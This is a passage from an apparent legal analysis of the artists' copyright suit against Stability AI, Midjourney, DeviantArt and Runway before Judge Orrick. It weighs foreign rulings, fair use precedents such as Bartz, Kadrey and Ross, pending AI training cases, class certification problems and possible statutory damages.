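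OpenAI also relied on an exception in German law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court applied the exception to copies made while preparing the training data, but not to training the model itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

OpenAI's appeal is pending before Munich's higher regional court, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a page in a law firm's case tracker. In July 2026 the lower court largely sided with GEMA again, this time in a case against the AI music company Suno over six songs. That judgment isn't final either, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the German music site laut.de.

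The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* says that the Munich decision "directly contradicts" the London one. The courts' reasoning does differ, but differences in the evidence explain much of the gap. GEMA proved that the models it sued over had reproduced particular songs, while Getty did not claim that the model in its case contained particular photographs. A judge could accept both results by treating a model as a copy only of the works that someone can retrieve from it.

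On that approach, the artists would win or lose the model theory picture by picture. They might also find it harder to retrieve their works than GEMA did. Widely repeated song lyrics have one correct next word at each point, but a generated picture can resemble a painting to any degree, and people may disagree about whether it is close enough.

### Why neither ruling binds Judge Orrick

On US copyright law, Orrick must follow the Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit. Smith was interpreting a British statute and the Munich judges were applying German and European law, so neither decision controls what "copy" means in the American act. The eight artists took no part in either case, so the companies can't hold them to Getty's concession about what Stable Diffusion stores.

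He may still find the foreign rulings helpful. In August 2024 he told Runway that it could cite other judges' opinions as persuasive authority, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The companies will presumably cite *Getty*, which concerned some of the same models, and the artists will prefer *GEMA*, which dealt with the claim they are making. *GEMA* seems the better guide on the legal point, because Smith never had to decide what would follow if a claimant proved that Stable Diffusion had memorized a work. The 2025 fair use ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta* is of little help because, as Taylor Wessing notes, the judge discussed memorization only as a possible harm to the market for books and didn't consider whether the weights were copies.

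The London case may be most useful as an example of how to handle the evidence. The two sides' experts agreed on so much about how Stable Diffusion works that Smith mainly had to decide what a statute meant. If the experts in California agree as much, Orrick could decide the model theory at summary judgment instead of leaving it to a jury.

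## The fair use defense

Even if Orrick finds that Stable Diffusion contains none of the artists' pictures, he will have to decide whether the companies could lawfully download those pictures for training. The companies' main defense is fair use. If the artists prove that the model contains their pictures, the companies will need the same defense for the models they sell or give away.

Orrick has not ruled on fair use in this case. As of November 5, 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). The main rulings so far concern text.

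### The four factors and the burden of proof

The Copyright Act tells judges to consider four factors:

- **Purpose and character of the use**, including whether it is commercial
- **Nature of the copyrighted work**, since creative works get more protection than factual ones
- **Amount used**, compared with the whole of the copyrighted work
- **Effect on the market** for the work, or on its value, including markets the owner has not yet entered

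A judge weighs the factors together, so a company can win even if one or two weigh against it. The result may also differ from one copy to another, so Orrick could find that the copies a company made during training were fair use but that a generated picture reproducing someone's painting was not.

Fair use is a defense, so the companies must prove it. In *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020), the Ninth Circuit confirmed that this burden includes showing a lack of market harm. But if a company offers good evidence that it did no such harm, the artists will need evidence of their own to get past summary judgment.

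### Three rulings on AI training

***Bartz v. Anthropic*** concerned books by three authors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, had bought and scanned millions of printed books and had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, who sat on the same court as Orrick, ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use. He considered the training highly "transformative", meaning that Anthropic had used the books for a very different purpose from the authors'. The authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books, and Alsup said such a claim would have made it a different case.

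He treated the pirated books separately, ruling that keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) makes this distinction in its headline. The parties settled before a trial over the library.

***Kadrey v. Meta*** came out the same week, from Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama language models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria also found the training highly transformative, but he thought AI companies would usually need permission because their models can produce enough competing work to damage the market for the originals. The authors lost because they had hardly argued this point and had no real evidence of such harm. Meta had an expert who found no effect on sales of their books, and tests in which Llama never reproduced more than about 50 words from any of the books.

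In a summary of the rulings, Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering" on the authors' side. That description is harsh but close to what Chhabria wrote. Both judges also limited their rulings to the evidence before them, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out, so neither ruling covers AI training in general.

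*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is the first case on AI training and fair use to reach a US appeals court, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a rival search engine using AI. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions, and used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The finished product showed users passages from the opinions, which anyone may copy, but did not show the headnotes.

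Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against ROSS in February 2025 over 2,243 headnotes, and the Third Circuit affirmed on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the appeals court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose" and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. It had advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to ROSS.

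| Factor | *Bartz* (training only) | *Kadrey* | *Ross* (trial court) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | The authors | The authors | ROSS |
| Amount used | Anthropic | Meta | ROSS |
| Market effect | Anthropic | Meta, for lack of contrary evidence | Thomson Reuters |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

In all three cases, the side that won on purpose and market effect won overall. Bibas called market effect the single most important factor. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, objected that the Supreme Court no longer ranks the factors so rigidly, though he thought the finding of market harm might be reasonable on the facts.

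Commentators disagree about how broadly the *Ross* appeal ruling applies. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) sees it as a threat to companies like those the artists are suing. He writes for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance calls the ruling a disservice to fair use.

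Madigan may be overreading the ruling. The Third Circuit noted that ROSS's product was "not a generative AI" and created no new expression. Thomson Reuters had stressed the same point in its brief, and even accepted that "there may be factual circumstances where such copying is a fair use", as Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* reports. But the ruling shows that a company can lose even if its product never displays what it copied. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expected the parties in generative AI cases to test almost immediately how far the ruling applies.

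### Whether a generator uses pictures for a new purpose

The Supreme Court's latest decision on the first factor, *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), also concerned pictures. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let an artist, Andy Warhol, use one of the photographs as a reference for a single illustration. Warhol made a series of pictures from it. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's publisher, Condé Nast, paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put another picture from the series on a magazine cover, and paid Goldsmith nothing.

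The foundation argued that Warhol had transformed the photograph by giving it a new meaning. The Court ruled seven to two that this was not enough. Both pictures were portraits of Prince that their owners licensed to magazines for stories about him, so the foundation's use had substantially the same purpose as Goldsmith's. It was also commercial, and the foundation had no other good reason for using her photograph. The Court decided only on that 2016 license and left open whether Warhol's other uses of the series were fair.

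*Warhol* gives the artists their best argument about the purpose of the use. People can put a generator's pictures on book covers, in games and in advertisements, where they might otherwise have used an illustrator's work. If a company copies Rutkowski's fantasy paintings so that its customers can make fantasy paintings, its purpose looks much like his. Producing pictures that look new doesn't help the company, because Warhol's portrait also looked new.

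The companies will answer that the artists are making the wrong comparison. Nobody looks at the training copies, which the companies use to adjust a model's weights, whereas the artists made their pictures for people to see. Two earlier Ninth Circuit decisions, *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), support this answer and bind Orrick unless *Warhol* has undermined them. In both cases, search engines had copied whole photographs to show small versions in their results. The court found fair use because the search engines used the pictures to help people find things, not for their artistic value. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit had also excused a game maker that copied entire programs to learn how to make compatible games.

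The Copyright Alliance has rejected such comparisons in a brief supporting authors and publishers who are suing OpenAI. Its lawyers say the image search cases are different and that *Warhol* significantly undermines the fair use rulings on which AI companies rely. They have a point about search, because a search engine sends people to the original picture, while a generator gives them another picture to use. The *Sega* comparison is harder to dismiss, because Accolade also copied to make something that competed with the owner's products.

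The disagreement is about which purpose counts, the immediate one of training a model or the eventual one of producing pictures. In *Warhol*, the Court said to examine the particular use that the copyright owner complains about. For the training claim, that use is copying images to train the model, and focusing on it favors the companies. But companies train generators only to make pictures with them, so Orrick could treat training and producing pictures as parts of one use.

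The companies will probably win this factor for training in general. Alsup and Chhabria both knew about *Warhol* and still found training highly transformative, and Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) describes a developing judicial consensus on the point. But that consensus concerns "general-purpose" models. A language model can write code, translate a letter or summarize a contract, so most of its uses are far removed from selling a novel, whereas Midjourney mostly makes pictures, as the artists suing it do.

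The US Copyright Office addressed this difference in a May 2025 report on generative AI training. It thought training would often be transformative. But if a company trained a model on a particular type of work to produce content for the same audience, the Office thought that use would be modestly transformative at best. It didn't reach a single answer for all training, and its opinion doesn't bind judges.

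Midjourney has the most to lose if Orrick follows this reasoning. It advertised its product with its founder's list of artists, so it will find it harder to argue that the product has little to do with what illustrators sell.

All four companies are also businesses, which counts somewhat against them. Stability AI and Runway can point out that they gave models away, though a free release can still serve a commercial strategy. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the OpenAI litigation, that commerciality is "essentially irrelevant" in those cases because the training is so transformative.

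### Creative works and whole pictures

The artists should win the second factor because paintings and comics are creative works, which copyright protects most strongly. ROSS won it because headnotes describe the law and leave their writers little room for invention. MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use* reports that one of the lawyers told the Third Circuit that headnotes are "not like poetry". But the second factor rarely decides a case. The authors won it in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* and still lost. The Ninth Circuit gave it only slight weight in *Kelly*, partly because the photographer had already put his pictures on the internet, as the artists here have.

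The third factor, the amount copied, also seems at first to clearly favor the artists, since training uses whole pictures. The companies will say that they needed whole pictures because a model can't learn how people compose a landscape from a corner of one. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in *Kelly* and treated the factor as neutral.

Some judges also focus on how much of the work reaches the public. Bibas found that this factor favored ROSS for that reason, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. In a June 2025 order about Midjourney's other training data, Cisneros, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cited a similar decision, *Hachette v. Internet Archive*.

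On this approach, the third factor depends largely on what the generators produce. Stability AI will probably win this factor, even though it copied entire images, unless an expert can get Stable Diffusion to produce a recognizable copy of a registered comic. In that case, the company could no longer argue that the public sees none of Andersen's work.

### Three kinds of market harm

The fourth factor concerns the market for the copyrighted works themselves, which is a difficulty for these artists because much of an illustrator's income comes from commissions for new pictures. If a client generates a dragon instead of hiring Brom, he loses a job, but not necessarily the sale or licensing of any dragon he has already painted. The artists therefore need to distinguish between their income from existing works and their income from new ones. The income breakdowns that Cisneros ordered in November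 2026 should help both sides do this.

Judges also ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, so for this factor, the artists do not have to show that Runway alone caused prices to fall.

| Kind of harm | Evidence from the artists | Evidence from buyers and licensing markets |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of a particular work | Generated pictures close to a registered work, and lower sales or license fees for it | Customers who used the generated picture instead |
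| Lost fees for training licenses | Offers, contracts or requests showing that the artist could license pictures for training | Prices in comparable deals, and a practical way to pay individual illustrators |
| A flood of competing images | Income from existing works before and after August 2022 | Prices and sales for each type of illustration, compared with types that generators affect less |

Courts most readily accept harm from the **replacement of a particular work**. If someone can generate a near-copy of an Andersen strip and print it on a mug, she may lose a sale. But this would be hard for her to prove, because researchers recovered very few training pictures from an early version of Stable Diffusion, and a customer who wants a *Sarah's Scribbles* mug can buy one. An imitation of her style would not count as this kind of harm, because it doesn't replace a particular strip.

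**Lost licensing fees** are easier to describe but may not count as market harm. The artists can argue that the companies should have paid to train on their pictures and that each unpaid use cost them a fee. The objection is that this argument is circular, because a fee is owed only if the copying was not fair use. Alsup and Chhabria rejected this kind of harm. Bibas accepted it, holding that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", as Ballard Spahr (2025) reports.

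The artists can try to answer the circularity objection by showing that people already pay for such licenses. In its brief, the Copyright Alliance cites a partnership between Getty Images and the AI company Perplexity, along with many deals for music and news. Two of the music deals are Stability AI's own partnerships with Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group, announced in late 2025. The artists could ask why a company that makes agreements with record labels can't make them with illustrators. Adobe has also marketed an image generator since 2023 that it says it trained on its stock library and on out-of-copyright material.

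Sag's brief supports neither side, but it contains the obvious replies. He argues that owners can't control a market for transformative uses, that some licenses buy only access or an end to litigation, and that "content licensing at internet scale is impossible". The last claim is too strong if it means nobody could build a useful generator from licensed pictures, but it is more convincing when applied to the LAION lists. At one cent a picture, licensing the 5.85 billion pictures in LAION-5B would cost $58.5 million, which a well-funded company might manage. But an artist with 200 pictures on the list would receive two dollars, and finding and paying that artist would cost far more. At a dollar a picture, the total would be $5.85 billion.

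The federal government has opposed compulsory payment for a different reason, which is industrial policy. In September 2026 the Justice Department told the judge in the OpenAI litigation that paid licensing would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage", according to Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*. This argument has little to do with whether a market for training pictures exists.

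**Market dilution** is the kind of harm closest to what the artists fear. Under this theory, generated pictures can hurt the artists' market without resembling their work, because generators produce so many pictures so cheaply that buyers pay less for illustration or stop looking for it. Chhabria thought this would often be decisive. Alsup had rejected the same idea two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well would produce too many competing books. Chhabria called that a poor comparison, because one person can use a language model to produce countless works with very little time or skill.

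The Copyright Office supported the dilution theory before Chhabria did, while admitting that it was new. The Justice Department has since opposed it. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the department called the theory "deeply flawed" because it would hold a company responsible for works that don't infringe anything. Neither agency's opinion binds Orrick.

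The Justice Department's objection has some force, because if Orrick counts the harm done by pictures that merely share an artist's style, he gives the artist some of the control over style that copyright law withholds. But the fourth factor concerns the effect of the company's copying, and it isn't obvious that the harm must come from a second infringement. ROSS, for example, lost even though its search results copied no headnotes.

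Proving dilution would take a serious economic study. Eight artists' incomes are too small a sample, and the pandemic and many other events affected the art business between 2020 and 2025. An economist would do better to compare types of illustration that generators affect to different degrees, such as fantasy art and hand-painted portraits. The companies would then question whether unlicensed copying caused the damage, since AI pictures might have flooded the market anyway. Adobe's generator supports their argument because a generator built from licensed pictures can also undercut an illustrator. The artists would reply that the companies, like Adobe, could have licensed the pictures they used.

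Fame may also affect artists and writers differently. Chhabria doubted that AI-generated books would take many sales from well-known authors, because readers seek out those authors in particular, and thought lesser-known writers had more to fear. But users of image generators can put a well-known artist's name in a prompt, so Rutkowski might be more exposed to lost sales than an unknown illustrator.

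### What carries over from text to pictures

The reasoning about training is the easiest to apply to image generators. Both language models and image generators learn by adjusting weights to reduce errors, and no one reads or views the training copies for pleasure in either case. If Orrick thinks Alsup and Chhabria were right about language models, he will need a reason to treat Stable Diffusion differently on the first factor.

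The judge could treat image generators differently from language models because the products do different things. Buyers can judge a picture at a glance and use it at once, while someone has to choose to read a machine-written novel. Generated pictures therefore compete more immediately with human work, which makes market dilution more plausible than it was in *Kadrey*.

Alsup's ruling about pirated books doesn't fit this case well. LAION's links lead to pictures on open web pages, many of them posted by the artists or with their permission, so the companies didn't need a pirate library to get them. The artists might compare Stability AI's stored downloads to Anthropic's permanent library, but they would have to show that Stability AI kept the pictures for some purpose beyond training. Evidence that a company knowingly trained on watermarked pictures would help the artists, but doing so isn't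 equivalent to downloading pirated books.

Judges in the text cases could also assume that users never received copies of the plaintiffs' works. The artists intend to dispute that. Sag (2026) explains in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that even the Justice Department wants courts to separate training from outputs that might infringe. A ruling that training is fair use would not automatically excuse a generated copy.

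### Rulings that could come before September 2027

Judges in at least three other cases are considering the same defense, and all three could rule before Orrick's hearing.

| Case | Judge | Material | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concord v. Anthropic* | Eumi Lee, Northern District of California | Song lyrics | Argued in October |
| *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* | Charles Breyer, Northern District of California | Books | Hearing on December 18 |
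| *In re OpenAI* | Sidney Stein, Southern District of New York | Books and news | Summary judgment motions pending |

*Concord v. Anthropic* will probably produce the next ruling. In March 2026, music publishers asked Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's answers (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). In April, Anthropic asked for the opposite ruling, arguing that the training was fair use and that users, not Anthropic, caused any lyrics to appear (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

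At a daylong hearing on October 21, Lee seemed open to the training defense. She also suggested that "mash-up" lyrics, which combine parts of different songs, might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. By October 30 she was less patient, calling Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complaining that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in the case, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She appears not to have ruled by early December. Her remarks are a weak guide to the result, but they suggest she may treat training and outputs separately.

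A ruling on mash-up lyrics would matter to the artists because it would be the closest thing Orrick has to a precedent on generated pictures that combine features of many illustrators' work. Such pictures are the nearest visual equivalent of a mash-up.

Publishers have also sued Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs. A judge dismissed those claims in November but allowed the publishers to try again (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). The dismissal doesn't help much in predicting how a judge would rule on fair use.

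In the *Mosaic* case, authors are suing MosaicML and its owner, Databricks. MosaicML admits that it downloaded Books3, a collection of pirated books. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) reports that Breyer moved the hearing from October 30 to December 18 and will also consider whether to exclude two witnesses. His views on market harm will matter more to the artists than his views on piracy.

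The OpenAI litigation is much larger. It combines about a dozen suits by authors and news publishers, and the publishers alone assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The Authors Guild and its fellow plaintiffs moved for summary judgment on September 4 (Authors Guild, 2026). Stein has since accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Midjourney and Runway joined one supporting OpenAI, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). They presumably expect a ruling about text to affect their own cases.

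The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither side. Rijo reports that the foundation considers OpenAI's training likely to be fair use, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers.

If Lee and Breyer take as long as the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* did, Lee would rule around the end of 2026 and Breyer in February 2027. Two more fair use disputes that could follow are on a list that ChatGPT Is Eating the World published in April 2026. One is authors' claims against NVIDIA before Judge Jon Tigar, with final briefs due in December 2026. The other is record companies' claims against Suno in Massachusetts, with motions due in January 2027.

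Orrick does not have to follow any of these judges or the Third Circuit. But Lee, Breyer and Tigar sit in his court and apply the same Ninth Circuit law, so he would need to explain any disagreement with them. If the three agree with each other, both sides will find their reasoning hard to avoid.

A Ninth Circuit decision would bind the judge in *Andersen*, but it will probably come too late. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked Chhabria to let them appeal his fair use ruling early (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). As of late July 2026, Contreras listed no such appeal, only a trial on other issues. In *Ross*, the appeal ruling came more than 19 months after the trial judge's decision. At that pace, if *Concord* were decided at the end of the year and appealed immediately, the appeal ruling would come in the summer of 2028.

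Opening expert reports are due on December 8, 2026, probably before Lee or Breyer rules. If the artists' economist leaves dilution out of that report, there may be little room to add it later if another judge makes it the central issue. After *Kadrey*, the artists' lawyers should have a dilution study ready by the deadline.

### What a jury could still have to decide

Fair use mixes fact and law, so Orrick may be able to decide the whole defense at summary judgment. In 2023, Bibas planned to leave much of the defense in *Ross* to a jury because he thought the parties disagreed about the facts of ROSS's training and about whether the public gained more from protecting the creator or the copier. Two years later he concluded that they mostly disagreed about how the law applied to facts they accepted, so he decided the defense himself, according to Jenner & Block's *Court decides that use of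 copyrighted works in AI training*. ROSS lost partly because it hadn't produced enough evidence that it wasn't building a market substitute, or that no market for training data could exist, as Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains.

Orrick could do the same with transformation. The two sides largely agree on what happens during training, and whether that amounts to a new purpose is mainly a legal question. A jury should not need to decide anything on the second factor.

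Market harm is more likely to reach a jury. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court gave it as an example of a factual question that can lie underneath the judge's final decision, along with the amount copied. If the experts disagree and each has decent evidence, the jurors might have to answer questions such as these:

- Did a generator produce recognizable copies of a plaintiff's registered picture in ordinary use?
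- Did customers use generated pictures in place of that work?
- Was there a working market for training licenses when the company copied the picture, or was one likely to develop?
- Did generated images lower the value of the artist's existing works, and would a generator trained on licensed pictures have done the same?
- Did Midjourney use its watermark filter to avoid copyrighted art or to find it?

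The answers could differ by artist and by company. A jury might find that Stable Diffusion reproduces an Andersen comic but nothing by Manchess, or that DeviantArt used Zhang's photographs without harming their market.

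## Who could join the class and how much money is at stake

If the evidence of copying and market harm differs from picture to picture, the companies have a good argument against letting artists sue them as a class. Most of the money at stake depends on whether that argument succeeds, because the eight artists own a modest number of registered works and a class might own hundreds of thousands.

### The tests for a class action

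The artists have to prove that their proposed class meets the requirements of Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, because at this stage Orrick can't assume the complaint's allegations are true.

| Test | What the artists must show | How it looks here |
|---|---|---|
| Numerosity | Too many people to join the suit one by one | Easy |
| Commonality | At least one shared question whose answer matters to everyone's claim | Fairly easy |
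| Typicality | The named artists' claims resemble those of the other members | Depends on the company and the claim |
| Adequacy | Competent lawyers, and no serious conflict between the named artists and the rest | Possible conflicts between types of artist |
| Predominance | The shared questions outweigh the individual ones | The main dispute |

If the class seeks damages, Orrick must also find that one class action would work better than many separate suits.

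In the January 2026 *Joint Case Management Statement*, the artists listed questions they see as common to the class, including whether the companies copied works for training, whether fair use excuses any copying, and what damages the companies owe. The companies say individual questions would outweigh these.

The training claim is best suited to a class action. A company that ran the same software over a long list of links treated every artist's work in much the same way and for the same purpose, so one expert can describe the process for all of them. Market harm is harder to prove for a whole class. The dilution theory helps the artists because it concerns the market for illustration in general, while a lost sale of one comic strip affects only its owner.

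The model theory is less suited to a class action. If Orrick decides that a model is a copy only of the works it can be made to reproduce, the experts would have to test each picture. The trade dress claim against Midjourney is even less suited, because each artist must define a distinctive look and prove that buyers recognize it. Thousands of artists probably could not do that in one trial.

Law360's *Meta Nears Beating Cert. Bid By Artist Suing Over IP In Ads* reports that a California federal judge was inclined to refuse to certify a class of artists who say Meta let advertisers use their work, because she was concerned about commonality and typicality. But that case involves many advertisers using different pictures, while each company in *Andersen* allegedly worked from the same lists.

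### The classes the artists have proposed

The third amended complaint proposes more classes than the earlier versions did, according to MLex, whose summary doesn't give their wording. The artists told Orrick only that the new complaint "refines" the definitions. The 2023 complaint at least shows how they first divided the group. Alongside a general damages class, the August 2024 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes two narrower definitions:

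- **DeviantArt subclass:** members of the damages class who had a DeviantArt account, posted copyrighted work there, and had that work used to train an AI image product
- **Midjourney named artists:** people or businesses on Midjourney's list of names whose names users typed into prompts

Membership in the second group would depend on Midjourney's records of what users typed, if it kept them.

A class definition must not make membership depend on winning the case. In a lawsuit by authors and artists against Google, Judge Eumi Lee struck out a class limited to people whose copyrights Google had infringed in training its models. If Google had won, that class would have had no members, so the ruling would have bound nobody. She allowed a new definition covering US residents who owned a US copyright in any work Google used for training, according to *Judge Lee strikes fail safe class allegations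 v Google in AI lawsuit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025).

The Google case is the closest guide to how certification might go here. Andersen and Zhang are also plaintiffs in it, and the *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* covers only registered works. The Saveri firm also signed the *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) reports that Lee questioned at a hearing on February 20, 2026, whether she could practically group the claims. Google already holds licenses for much of the content on its platforms. Courthouse News Service's *Authors, illustrators push for copyright owner class in case against Google AI* (2026) reports Google's argument that it needs no individual permission for material people upload.

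Lee had still not ruled in October 2026, when seven textbook authors were trying to join the case and lead their own subclass. According to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026), Google used their request to argue that ownership, licensing and damages must be proved separately for each work.

DeviantArt can most easily copy Google's licensing argument, because artists accepted its terms when they posted their work there. Stability AI, Runway and Midjourney allegedly took pictures from other people's websites, so they have fewer licenses to cite. All four companies can also dispute who owns the copyrights. An illustrator who painted a book cover or a game character may have sold the copyright or, under the terms of the job, never owned it.

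### How to match an artist to a training set

The artists' lawyers have already matched the plaintiffs' own pictures to the LAION lists. Doing the same for a whole class would take several steps:

1. **Find the picture.** A LAION entry doesn't reliably show who made or owns the picture. A search for an artist's name misses reposts with other captions and may also bring up fan art.
2. **Show that the company used it.** The link may have stopped working before the company tried to download the picture, or a filter may have removed it. Software can compare the artist's file with the company's stored images and find resized copies, though heavy cropping makes this harder.
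3. **Find the registration.** The Copyright Office's online catalog gives titles, names and dates, but doesn't show the pictures. Someone may have to check a registration for a whole collection against the files the artist sent the Office.
4. **Check ownership and dates.** The artist must still own the relevant rights and have registered early enough for the damages they want.
5. **Remove duplicates.** A comic strip that appears at 50 web addresses is still one work.

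Starting from the registrations would be more practical than starting from billions of links. Artists could submit registration numbers and image files, and software could look for those pictures in each company's training data. This would limit the search to works that could qualify for an award, though it wouldn't resolve disputes over licenses or ownership. The companies would need to provide usable records, but Stability AI produced its 100 terabytes without a list of contents.

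The Ninth Circuit doesn't make plaintiffs prove in advance that they can easily identify every class member. The companies can still argue that checking who belongs in the class would outweigh the questions its members have in common.

### Why book lists worked in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California certified a class of book owners in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in July 2025. His *Order on Class Certification* says an Anthropic co-founder downloaded 196,640 unauthorized books from a collection called Books3 in early 2021. Anthropic also took about five million books from Library Genesis and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, according to JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy*.

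Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training, so the class claims concerned only the pirated copies, and he didn't need to examine how AI training affected each author's market.

The final class covers books from LibGen and PiLiMi that appear on an agreed "Works List". Each book must have an ISBN or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent. The owner must have registered its copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. The list has 482,460 works, drawn from about seven million downloads.

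Those requirements made the owners easier to find. The settlement administrator used ISBN records and information from more than 170 publishers, and sent notices that reached potential owners of 99.5% of the works, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). By April 16, 2026, people had filed claims for 91.3% of the works on the list.

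Pictures have no equivalent of the ISBN, and many illustrators have no publisher to supply their contact details. LAION's captions are more like the records in Books3, which paired each book's text with a filename and was left out of the final *Bartz* class. If Orrick certifies a class, he will probably limit it similarly, to registered works that someone can identify in a particular company's files. That group would be much smaller than the "millions" the artists estimate.

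### The rules for statutory damages

A copyright owner can choose statutory damages instead of proving what the infringement cost them. The normal range is $750 to $30,000 per work, but a jury can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was breaking the law.

The award is per work, not per copy. If Stability AI copied the same painting 20 times for three models, the artist would get one award from Stability AI. The artist might get another from Midjourney if that company copied the painting separately, but companies that infringed together would share responsibility for one award.

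To qualify for statutory damages or recover lawyers' fees, an artist must have registered the picture before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing it. An artist who published a picture in 2018 and registered it in 2023, after hearing about this lawsuit, would be too late for copying that began in 2022. Further copying by the same company probably wouldn't help, because the Ninth Circuit treats a series of similar infringements as having started with the first one. Foreign artists can sue over foreign works without registering them, but they can't get statutory damages for unregistered works.

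The Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and Andersen registered 16 collections. If all 16 qualified and Orrick counted each collection as one work, a company would owe her between $12,000 and $480,000, or up to $2.4 million for willful infringement. She could receive much more if he counted each comic separately.

The Ninth Circuit gave artists some help in *VHT v. Zillow* (2023) by counting real estate photographs separately, though their owner had registered them in groups. The court considered whether each photograph had economic value of its own. In *Bartz*, a class member complained that the Works List counted each registration number as one work, even if the number covered several books, according to Courthouse News Service's *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026). The judge approved the list despite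 the complaint.

### An illustration with hypothetical numbers

Nobody yet knows how many pictures would qualify, so the figures below are illustrations, not estimates. They show what one company would owe, before lawyers' fees, if it lost on every work.

| Hypothetical number of eligible works | At the $750 minimum | At about $3,000, the *Bartz* rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $7.5 million | $30 million |
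| 100,000 | $75 million | $300 million |
| 1,000,000 | $750 million | $3 billion |

The middle row assumes 100,000 eligible works, or one for every 58,500 links in LAION-5B. If a jury awarded the $150,000 maximum for each work, the total would be $15 billion.

The artists would be unlikely to collect close to that much. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes that courts have repeatedly pointed to constitutional limits on huge combined awards. A company may also be unable to pay. But a large possible award doesn't prevent class certification. Anthropic argued in *Bartz* that it should, and Alsup rejected the argument.

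### The Anthropic settlement and its limits as a guide

Certification put great pressure on Anthropic. It faced a trial in December 2025 and said damages could "kill the entire company", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial* (2025). Judge Alsup refused to delay the trial, and by August 26 the parties had a settlement in principle.

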